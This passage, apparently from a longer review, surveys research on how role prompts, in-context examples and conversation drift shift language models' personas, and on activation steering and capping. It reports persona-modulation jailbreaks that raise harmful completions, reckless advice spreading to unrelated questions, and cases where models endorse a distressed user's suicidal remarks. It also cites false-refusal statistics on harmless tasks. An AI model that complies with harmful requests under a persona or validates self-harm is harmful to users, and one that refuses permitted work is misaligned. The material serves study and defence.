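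Wolf and colleagues also repeated the test on the pretrained version of the model. It changed more gradually, with a β of only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They conjecture that post-training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinctive, so that each sentence of it is stronger evidence. This is plausible because people on internet forums are often rude one moment and polite the next, while a rude sentence from a carefully trained assistant is a sign that something unusual is going on. The comparison covers only one pair of models and two behaviors, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

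### Counting examples instead of sentences

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a similar formula directly to the answers of chat models. They filled the context with up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had apparently answered as a particular persona would. Each question asked whether the assistant would say a given statement, and each answer was yes or no. The main experiments used five persona datasets, which covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. After these examples, they asked a new question from the same dataset and recorded the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer.

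They also steered the models. Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing text. Their formula combines the effects of examples and steering:

log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1 − η)

N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any examples, and γ sets how much evidence the examples supply. m is the strength of the steering, and a converts it into log odds. The exponent η (α in Bigelow and colleagues' notation) makes later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues allow for the same discount in an appendix. If the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks in proportion to 1/n^η, with η below 1, the total still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still works.

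The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1 − η))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and η = 0.5. The crossover then comes at 6² = 36 examples. If steering raises b by 2, to −4, the crossover falls to 4² = 16 examples.

| Examples in context | Probability of the persona's answer | With steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 9 | 5% | 27% |
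| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.8% |

In this invented case, a tester who stopped after nine examples would see the persona's answer one time in twenty and might conclude that the examples had little effect, even though the log odds would already be halfway to the crossover. Probability is a poor measure of how close a model is to changing, because it barely moves while the log odds are far below zero and then rises quickly.

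The formula fitted the measured answers very well. Across the five datasets, its predictions for Llama-3.1-8B had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. Predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, although Qwen's crossover correlation was lower, at 0.91. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also followed the curve, with a correlation of 0.98, but it adopted the personas after only a few examples, so its greater size evidently didn't make it more resistant to them.

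The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four numbers for each combination of model and dataset, using averages over 100 random sequences of examples. They held out some steering strengths, not longer contexts, so most predictions filled gaps between strengths that the fit had covered. Many of the values also sat on a plateau near 1, which almost any S-shaped curve would match. The crossover result is better evidence because the crossover is where the behavior changes. Neither result shows that the curve still holds at a thousand examples or that it describes any one conversation.

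### What the evidence account predicts about persistence

In both models, the log odds of a role work roughly like a running total. A common role starts with a higher total than a rare one, and each piece of text can raise or lower it. Text that is equally likely whatever the role leaves the total unchanged. A question about taxes therefore needn't end the pirate persona, because users ask pirates and ordinary assistants about taxes in much the same words.

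A reply in character adds evidence for the role, and a refusal or a reply out of character subtracts it. The two-state example in the previous section gave a model the same chance of leaving its role on every turn. On the evidence account, that chance falls as in-character replies accumulate, because a stray out-of-character sentence has more evidence to outweigh. If the probability of bad behavior is already one in 26 billion, a refusal can't lower it noticeably, but it can still lower the log odds by tens of units. Later messages that push toward the behavior then have to make up that whole drop.

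Bigelow and colleagues' derivation can be used to estimate how hard a role is to dislodge. It counts an example that contradicts the persona as evidence against that persona, although their experiments used only examples that agreed with it. With the invented values above and no steering, returning the model to even odds would take five contrary replies after 49 in-character ones, and 32 after 100. A role that has held for a long time should therefore take much longer to reverse, even though each new example has a smaller effect than the last.

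If a model is an exact mixture of personas, its own replies can't change the average weight of any persona. Suppose a prompt leaves a pirate persona with a weight of 0.2. One time in five, the model writes a pirate reply, and with that reply in its context, nearly all the weight shifts to the pirate. The other four times, it writes a plain reply, and the pirate's weight drops to nearly zero. The average weight is still 0.2, but each conversation has settled on one persona.

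If real models behaved like this, gradual persona drift would have to come from text the model didn't write, mainly the user's messages. Drift that appears even when those messages favor neither persona would be evidence against the exact mixture. It could mean that the model gives less weight to old text than to recent text, which the mixture formula doesn't allow.

The account also predicts which roles can survive without the prompt that started them. A pirate's voice shows in nearly every sentence, so after ten replies the transcript contains plenty of evidence for the role, and deleting the instruction might make little difference. A goal can leave much less evidence. An agent told to buy from the supplier with the lowest emissions would make the same purchases as an agent that only wanted to save money, if that supplier were also the cheapest. Even fifty such purchases would contain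 almost no evidence of the original goal, so the goal would probably disappear if the system prompt were deleted.

### Playing a part on request

Simple counting wrongly predicts that a model will stay in a long-running role after the user asks it to stop. Even after a hundred replies as a pirate, a model will normally drop the role when asked. The running total can account for this only if that one sentence has an enormous weight.

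A better explanation is that the replies were never strong evidence of a pirate persona. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about training. Models trained to insert security flaws into code unasked can become malicious in unrelated conversations, but this doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly request flawed code. Insecure code suggests malice if nobody asked for it, but if the user requested it, it suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play.

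The same reasoning should apply to prompts, although those experiments changed the weights. The default assistant would talk like a pirate if a user asked, so the hundred pirate replies that follow such a request are evidence of an assistant playing a role. That assistant keeps the role through any number of tax questions and drops it when the user says so. If no request explains the pirate replies, they are better evidence of an actual pirate, and the model might be less likely to stop when asked.

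This complicates Wolf and colleagues' division into two components. An assistant that plays a villain on request writes sentences that, judged individually, belong to P₋, but it would return to P₊'s behavior at the next request. The theorems exclude such an assistant because they assume that the ill-behaved component has a negative average score after every possible prompt, including a request to stop. The framework can't establish that a role persists, because it already assumes persistence. A fairer test would include a third component, an assistant that is only acting, and look for prompts that distinguish it from the character it plays.

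### How well the account holds up

Wolf and colleagues' evidence is weakest on the central question of whether a real model is a mixture of P₋ and P₊. They couldn't extract these components from a real model, so they used stand-ins, which were copies of Llama models fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of text. They argue that a stand-in should resemble the true component if the model's original training included similar text, which is reasonable but hard to check. They also found that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to separate desirable from undesirable statements, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviors. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they contain two components whose weights change as Bayes' rule requires.

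The theorems also concern only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues note that longer outputs would need to be scored as a whole. In the Llama test, they classified each reply by its first sentence alone, so a reply with a disagreeable opening could continue in either direction. The experiment covers a single step under the previous section's definition of a sustained policy. The prediction about later turns comes from the mixture model, and the test didn't follow the conversation far enough to check it.

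Bigelow and colleagues measured more, but in a narrower setting. Every answer was yes or no, the new question always came from the same dataset as the examples, and most of the models were small. The formula also failed when steering exceeded a certain strength, which differed between datasets. Beyond that point, the models' answers moved toward even odds of yes and no, even when the context contained many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the model represents the relevant belief in a way their method can't reach.

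A rival explanation is that the models were copying a pattern in their context without taking on any character. Simply repeating the same answer can't account for the results, since the persona's answer was yes for half the statements and no for the other half. But a model could do well by giving the opposite of its usual answer. Post-training makes models reject statements typical of a psychopath, so reversing their answers would produce the psychopath's answers.

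Another experiment by Bigelow and colleagues makes it harder to dismiss the idea that the model only copies patterns. They gave a model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" consistently swapped, so it had to learn a false labeling scheme from the examples. No persona was involved, yet the same formula fitted the results with a correlation of 0.96. The model needed many more examples than in the persona tasks. On the evidence account, the swapped scheme has a lower starting probability or its examples are less telling. If the model only copies, the swapped scheme may just be a harder pattern to pick up. The curve describes how quickly a behavior takes hold, and it looks much the same with or without a persona.

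Personas that a model already favors offer a partial answer. Bigelow and colleagues tested traits such as an interest in science, where a model's usual answers mostly match the persona's, so reversing them would be a mistake. The formula still fit the results, though less closely, with a correlation of 0.87. A rule of always giving the opposite answer can't explain these cases, but a more general tendency to continue any pattern in the context could. Agents that repeat their earlier actions also show such a tendency.

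Some prompts change a model's replies without seeming to be evidence about anyone. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make open models comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model treats such a string as evidence that the Assistant is compliant. They suspect that the string exploits a fault in the model to force the first few words of agreement, and that the model then infers from those words that the Assistant is compliant. They may be right about the second step, since a reply that begins by agreeing is evidence about the Assistant. But the first step would then be an exception to the theory, which matters to anyone using the theory to predict which prompts are safe.

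A model might treat examples as evidence about the speaker or only copy their pattern, and these two explanations predict different behavior when the subject changes. After 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a narcissist, a model that has only learned how to answer such questions should still write an ordinary apology email. If the answers have made a narcissistic speaker more likely, the model should write a worse apology and divide credit for a shared project less fairly. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that provides some support for this broader change. Chen and colleagues found that in-context examples of a trait move a model's activations along the same directions as training on that trait does. Bigelow and colleagues did not ask their models to write an email, so their excellent fit doesn't show whether the 128 answers made a narcissistic speaker more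 likely or only taught the model to answer the questionnaire.

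## Prompts that assign a role: what they change and how widely

Most people give a model a role by describing it in a sentence or two, or by setting up a situation in which somebody would naturally talk a certain way. A less usual way is to give the model a long list of a narcissist's questionnaire answers. These three kinds of prompt give the model different information, and their effects spread to other subjects to different degrees.

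### Descriptions, scenarios and examples

A role description names a character or lists its traits. Telling a model that it is a cardiologist gives it almost no information about how to write a heart failure guideline, so it must fill in the rest from what it learned about cardiologists in training. Because the description is usually a request, it is also evidence of an assistant playing a cardiologist at least as much as of an actual one.

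A scenario describes a situation and a job to do in it. It may not mention anyone's personality, but text about a situation tends to show people behaving in ways typical of that situation. Stories about disease outbreaks, for example, often show investigators interviewing patients.

Example exchanges show a behavior without naming it. The prompt contains several questions that an assistant has apparently answered, and the model continues in a way consistent with those answers.

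Prompts often combine these forms. Before each agent task, *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) placed a short exchange in which the user assigned a demographic role and the assistant agreed to help. The scripted reply was an ordinary offer of help. It gave the model evidence that the assistant had accepted the role, but no example of how the character speaks or acts.

### When the story matters more than the role

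*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) compares a role description with a scenario, using three text games with the same structure and different stories. The agent is a student tracing a disease on an island, a support engineer with a computer fault, or a detective looking for a stolen diamond. Each game has four stages, and on each turn the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move. Three models played the games with ten personas based on learning styles, such as a methodical reader and a sociable collaborator. The persona descriptions were the same in every game.

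The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the detective game. Within a single game, success rates still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the agent's persona. But the persona's effects rarely carried over to other games. A program trained to recognize the ten personas from actions in one game identified them in another game 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

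The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on what Wang and colleagues chose to compare. The ten learning styles are fairly similar, while the three stories differ widely, and a persona bent on sabotage would presumably have explained more. The computer game supports the objection that good investigators should adapt to the case, since agents that read more succeeded more often. But in the medical game, talking more went with failure in two of the three models, and so did testing more in the detective game.

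Personas carried over better when their descriptions named something the agent could do. Wang and colleagues rewrote the collaborative persona in abstract language, removing the words "conversation" and "discussion". Its consistency across games, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. They call this a 95% drop, but that overstates the result, because randomly shuffled persona labels scored above 0.33 one time in twenty. A similar rewrite of a persona that examines every source once is better evidence, because that persona's consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

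These games meet two of the requirements for a sustained policy, because they vary the setting and measure actions instead of self-description. They don't test how long the policy lasts, because the software cleared the agent's context between stages, carried over only its last answer and supplied a new reminder of the persona.

### Roles that change what a model refuses

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used personas to get models to answer harmful requests, a method they named "persona modulation" in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. The method raised GPT-4's rate of harmful completions from 0.23% to 42.5%. They scored only the first reply to each request.

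In the more recent *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic hate speech to train detection software. They asked models for negative statements about 34 identity groups, either directly or through a character with a written profile, and report 3,400 prompts per condition for each of three commercial models.

| Model | Refused the direct request | Refused with a persona |
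|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

These drops can't be attributed to the persona alone, because the persona prompts also presented the request as fiction and no condition tested either one separately.

The comparison may have a larger problem. The three persona figures match, to the decimal, the refusal rates in the project's full run of 155,380 prompts per model, and half of those prompts asked for positive views of a group. If the figures come from that run, some of the drop occurs because models refuse positive requests less often. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate for negative requests could then be as high as 59%, still 37 percentage points below the direct rate. For Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3-Haiku, the persona might have made no difference to negative requests.

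Although the models refused less often, they still wrote little hate speech, which shows that a model can accept a role and then write a mild version of it. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automated judges classified it that way. By this standard, 3.6% of what GPT-4o-mini wrote in the full run was hate speech, and the rates for the other two models were about 4%.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied the opposite mistake, false refusal, in which a model declines a harmless task. They gave 16 open models three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness and rating a text's offensiveness. The prompts mentioned one of 15 personas, such as a Black person, a Muslim person or an able-bodied person. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic tasks, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and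 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings.

Personas had less effect on how often models refused to rate offensiveness in newer versions of Llama and Qwen, but more effect in a newer version of Gemma. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time with a persona and about 75% without one, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time with one. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the time with a persona and never without one, and Qwen2.5-32B never refused at all. The first 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma refused 0.2% of the time with a persona, while Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the time with one, nearly always because of the persona. The study included no models larger than 32 billion parameters.

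The wording of the task also affected how often Gemma 2 9B refused. It refused about 40% of the prompts that allowed a free-form answer. Those prompts made up a third of the total, which is enough to account for nearly all of its refusals. When the prompt called for only a label, the model almost always gave one, whatever its persona.

Zhang and colleagues found that personas made refusals much rarer, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that personas made them more common, though this increase is disappearing in some model families. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of request. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues studied tasks such as rating the politeness of a sentence, which a model should not refuse. Newer models in two families rarely make that error, so a persona can raise their refusal rate only by bringing the error back. Zhang and colleagues studied requests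 for hate speech, which the models normally refuse, so a persona could lower the refusal rate a lot. Fixing false refusals wouldn't necessarily make a model better at turning down a hateful request from a fictional character.

The personas also differed greatly. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a full character profile and asked it to write in that character's voice. The prompts that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list for the logic task only ask how a person from a given group would label the sentences, which is more like asking for a prediction than assigning a role. A bare mention of a group next to an offensive text may make a harmless task resemble a dangerous one, while a character profile for a story may do the opposite.

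Both studies scored single replies. Zhang and colleagues also asked each character only for its opinion of a group, so we don't know whether playing the character would have made the model ruder, or changed its reply at all, if the next message had asked for help with an unrelated task such as a spreadsheet.

### Narrow bad examples and unrelated questions

Research on emergent misalignment is directly about how far a behavior spreads. The term first described models such as those that became malicious in unrelated conversations after training on insecure code. Something similar can happen without any change to the weights, when the bad examples are only in the prompt.

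In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight example exchanges in which an assistant offered reckless financial advice, followed by one of 64 questions. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples, and did the same with reckless advice about extreme sports. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer was coherent and how well aligned it was. It classed 30.6% of the answers as misaligned after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples.

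Many of the 64 questions were connected to money or danger, so Liu and colleagues also looked at 35 that were not. The rates barely changed, at 28.6% and 31.4%. In a later experiment, someone who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for help, and the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home.

The yes-or-no persona experiments lacked this change of subject. A model that had only learned to recommend bad investments would not be expected to give bad advice about loneliness. The model may still have learned a general rule, such as always recommending the most extreme option, without taking on a reckless character, and single answers to separate questions don't easily distinguish the two.

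The same advice had almost no effect when the prompt presented it as excerpts from documents, and fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned. This fits the idea that context works as evidence about the speaker, since quoting someone else's bad advice is weak evidence about the person quoting it. Liu and colleagues reversed the result by asking the model to continue in the manner of the documents, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68% in one experiment. The same request produced no misaligned answers when the documents were safe.

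A role description produced more misaligned answers than examples did. With a description of a misaligned character and no examples, 69% of answers were misaligned in the financial version and 42% in the sports version, compared with 41% and 23% with eight examples in the same experiment. A description can state a general disposition outright, whereas a model has to infer one from eight pieces of financial advice.

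Two other results are harder to explain with the evidence account. If examples simply add up, a longer list should be at least as effective as a short one. But the misalignment rate was about 40% with two, four or eight financial examples, 27% with sixteen and 8% with sixty-four. Refusals became more common as the prompts grew longer, so the model may have detected from the long run of terrible advice that something was wrong. Liu and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because they used only one collection of examples, and the ones they added later may have been less effective.

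Liu and colleagues put the bad financial advice into earlier turns of a chat, as if the model had written it, and ended with a neutral message. Gemini gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.1 never did. When the final message asked the model to keep to the earlier pattern, the rates rose to 52% for Gemini and 35% for Grok. If a model's past replies were strong evidence about its character, that history should have had more effect by itself. This weakens the case that a role can persist through past replies alone, though a model may respond differently to answers it wrote than to ones researchers inserted.

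When the bad advice was in a tool's results, followed by the same request to continue, Gemini's rate was 45% and Grok's was 1%. Agents read tool results constantly, so this difference could matter a lot in practice.

The examples had no clear effect on most of the other models. Grok gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after the financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 gave them 6% of the time after examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each model per condition, so they could easily have missed a true rate of a few percent. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent effect, even with up to 128 examples.

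A contrary instruction also stopped the behavior. Liu and colleagues started with prompts that explicitly asked Gemini to follow the bad examples. These prompts produced misaligned answers between 40% and 56% of the time, including on subjects the examples never mentioned. When the researchers added a higher-priority system message telling the model to treat the examples as untrusted evidence, misaligned answers fell to 0 out of 105 in all four comparisons.

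Liu and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation and scored one answer. Their results are therefore strong evidence that the shift is broad in a susceptible model, but they don't show whether Gemini would still give reckless advice ten questions later in the same conversation.

### Scores from later turns

Many benchmarks test whether a model stays in character throughout a dialogue, but a role can also affect other things in later turns. Lu and colleagues had a model give an unrelated answer in a role, then made a harmful request and scored the harmfulness of the second reply. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed conversations for three to five turns.

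Researchers took real requests in which a user had assigned the model a role, such as a cardiologist asked for an emergency guideline, and wrote a second version of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions, with another model playing the user in later turns. The role usually made answers more expert. Ratings of expert depth rose by almost 20 points out of 100 for the four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 for GPT-5.4, but didn't improve for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

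The role also made every model worse at following explicit rules, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words. The share of answers that followed all the rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. The effect is surprisingly broad, because a role such as cardiologist doesn't conflict with a rule against commas. The drop remained when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, so longer answers don't explain it. Anyone who assigns a role to improve an answer's content may therefore want to check that the model still follows the other instructions.

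Ji and colleagues also tracked unsupported details, such as invented statistics and citations, in the Qwen models' responses at each turn. The score for avoiding them fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and had not recovered by the fifth. Conversations with an assigned role scored lower at every turn than those without one.

The score at each turn covered the whole conversation up to that point, so the apparent lasting effect may come from earlier replies. A statistic the model invented in its first reply would still count against it at turn five, even if it never invented another. Scoring the fifth reply alone would show whether the role was still affecting what the model wrote.

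The two versions are also harder to compare after the first turn, because the simulated user responded to what the model had said, so the two conversations could contain different questions from the second turn on. Ji and colleagues rated whether models stuck to their earlier claims and decisions, but whether the role helped or hurt depended on which model judged. The user's original request also stayed in the context, and the later messages continued the same task. Even a perfect score at turn five would only have shown that a model can keep answering medical questions as a cardiologist while the instruction to be one is still in its context.

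## How persona shifts appear in a model's internal activations

A score for a model's fifth reply reflects the question and everything said before it, as well as the role. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its activations. If the role produces a recognizable pattern in them, researchers can track that pattern from turn to turn and alter it to see whether the behavior changes.

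A chat model passes text through a stack of layers, about thirty to eighty in the models discussed here. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Projecting a point onto a direction gives a single number that measures how far the point lies along it.

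### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They did this separately for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. With help from another model, they listed 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
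3. The model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. It also gave 1,200 responses as itself, either with no system prompt or with one telling it to respond normally.
4. A second model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the failures.
5. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply and then over all the replies for a role. This gave one average point per role and one for the default assistant.
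6. They subtracted the mean of the fully played roles from the default assistant's average. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

Every character answered the same questions, so the subtraction should cancel most of what the answers had in common, such as their topics. A high projection means the model's activations resemble the default assistant's, and a low one means they resemble the average role's.

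Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, so the axis needs independent support. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role averages differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters like the bard and the ghost to ones like the evaluator and the consultant. The default assistant was almost at the end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the next nine directions. The biggest difference between characters inside these models therefore seems to be how much they resemble an assistant.

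The axis is still a coarse measure. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant along it, although the demon gives more harmful answers. The directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects a reply's topic and sentence structure.

### An assistant underneath the role

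Steering a model along the axis changes its behavior. Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, it took on the persona of a coder who prays to "the god of the code". Responses from Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical under strong steering.

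The unsteered answer fits the idea that a prompted role is often an assistant playing a part. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. It compared the default assistant with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

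The four roles kept many of the assistant's features. Most of the assistant's trait and identity features were almost absent when the model wrote stories. One feature, which makes the model validate a user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of replies for the assistant and for every role. This feature alone is weak evidence, because the users' messages were emotional and a kind janitor would comfort people too. A feature for being an artificial system or language model is harder to explain this way, because a janitor has no reason to have it. It was active in 47% to 98.9% of replies, depending on the role.

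Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active when the model spoke in character and rarely active when it answered as the assistant. Suppressing them made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a character. One of these features was active in nearly all the replies from the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% of the teacher's. Telling the model to act as a teacher evidently changes less inside it than telling it to act as a dog, which may be why professional roles feel like the ordinary assistant with extra expertise.

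### Which conversations cause drift

In those experiments, a prompt assigned the role. Lu and colleagues tested whether models also leave the default persona without such a prompt by having them talk to simulated users for up to 15 turns with no system prompt. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. Each model had 100 conversations of each kind with each of three simulated users.

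All three models drifted slightly during coding and writing conversations but stayed in the assistant's range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved far toward the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. They moved away from it when users disclosed something painful, asked for a particular literary voice, or insisted that they describe what being an AI feels like.

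The coding result covers only 15 turns of chat. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports behavioral drift in much longer sessions with coding agents, so coding doesn't keep a model in its default persona indefinitely.

In one of the more serious cases, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama over many turns. The model's projection slowly fell, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama's reply endorsed the idea. In another case, a user's family was worried about them, but Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". Neither user had asked the model to play a role. Lu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how often it happens.

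### Is the persona recomputed or stored?

A falling projection could mean that the model carries a state forward and each turn moves it a little further. It could also mean that the model computes each response afresh and the user's messages are becoming stranger.

Lu and colleagues tested how well the latest user message predicts the reply's position on the axis. They used 15,000 messages per model, each converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

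That conclusion favors recomputation, but stored states could produce the same two figures. Suppose the model's position carries over almost unchanged from one turn to the next, and users respond to the model's tone. For example, a user might write about awakening because the model has just claimed to be awake. The latest message would then predict the model's position well, because it reflects the previous position, but it would predict the change in position poorly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the earlier conversation.

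Recomputation can also explain both figures. Suppose that the latest message explains a share q of the variation in position, that the rest is independent noise, and that the effects of neighboring messages have a correlation of ρ. The share of the variation in the change that the message's effect explains is then

q(1 − ρ)² / (2q(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − q))

With q = 0.65 and ρ = 0.56, this is 0.10. A correlation of 0.56 is plausible, because someone who writes about grief on one turn usually does so on the next. The low figure for change may therefore only reflect conversations' tendency to stay on one subject. Subject could also explain much of the high figure for position, since whether a conversation is about code or therapy can be identified from a message, and the models' average positions differed between the two.

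Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who facilitates insider trading, and its activations began far from the assistant end of the axis. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, while requests for ordinary explanations moved them back. After enough explanations, Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. The instruction to play a broker was still in the context, so it did not permanently fix the model's position. The latest message may have had the most influence, or the model's own sober explanations may have accumulated as evidence for the assistant persona.

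A small pilot by Danilov and colleagues suggests that conversation history can also affect a model's persona features. They had another model play an emotional user for ten turns, in twelve conversations each with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. A feature for speaking in character was active from Gemma's first reply, while the corresponding feature in Llama started at zero and reached its usual role-playing level by about the fourth turn. If Llama's feature depended only on the latest message, an equally emotional first message should have activated it immediately. However, the simulated user was responding to Llama, so its later messages may have been more intense. An active feature also didn't always lead to strange behavior, since Llama kept giving safety refusals in three of its twelve conversations.

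One way around this problem is to change what the model has stored about the conversation without changing its text. As a model reads, it saves intermediate results for each token and reuses them when it processes later tokens. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. They shifted the saved results for the model's earlier replies by about 15% toward the assistant end at 16 of its layers.

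They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. A judge also scored the model's answers to 12 other questions from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious character). With the edit, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1.

The model apparently took its current persona partly from information it had saved about its earlier replies. The text fully determines this information, just as it determines the stored computation that providers reuse between requests. A persona can therefore be stored between replies and still disappear when software removes the text it came from.

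Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one model in one conversation. Adding an assistant-like signal to activations from earlier in the conversation might also sway a model that normally relies more on the text. Still, the edit left the text of every message unchanged, so the latest message can't be the only influence on the model.

In a second experiment, the researchers held Qwen near the assistant end only while it was writing. This kept its replies in the assistant's range but hardly changed the readings while it processed the user's messages. The researchers suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user while it processes those messages, then returns to its own persona when it starts to write. If so, anyone monitoring drift should take readings only from the model's replies.

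### From position to harm

Lu and colleagues also tested prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, using a dataset from Shah and colleagues. The three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of the requests with these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without them. Steering toward the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it, for instance from sabotaging a polluting business to organizing a boycott.

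In their two-turn experiment, the model answered an innocuous question in a role and then received a harmful request. They also measured the model's position during the first reply. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 innocuous questions to produce 2,750 first turns, and paired each with 440 harmful requests in separate conversations. The further a first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed first replies near the assistant end.

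Correlations of this size mean the first position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The difference between an angel and a demon accounts for some of the rest. The role prompt also stayed in the context for the second turn, so it may have shaped both replies directly. The measurement is useful in practice because a developer could notice an unusual position before anyone makes a harmful request.

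### Holding a model near its default

If drift along the axis contributes to harmful replies, preventing the drift should prevent some of them. Lu and colleagues tried this with activation capping, which leaves the model alone while its projection is in the normal range and corrects it when the projection falls too low. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the rule adds 3 units of v to bring the projection up to 5. If the projection is 6, the rule changes nothing. Constant steering would add a fixed amount of v in both cases, which is similar to permanently changing the starting odds of a persona.

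They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from the responses used to build the axis, and they report that this value is close to the default assistant's average. Capping worked only when they applied it at several neighboring layers. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

With these settings, harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

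After a 60% cut, a model that gave harmful answers 65% of the time would still give them about 26% of the time. The benefit may also be smaller on new prompts, because Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and layers using the same kinds of scores that they reported.

The four benchmarks didn't measure whether a capped model can still play roles that people want. A language tutor who plays a rude waiter for practice is also some distance from the default assistant. In the insider-trading case, the capped Qwen still took the role but redirected or refused the unethical requests, which is encouraging but only one conversation.

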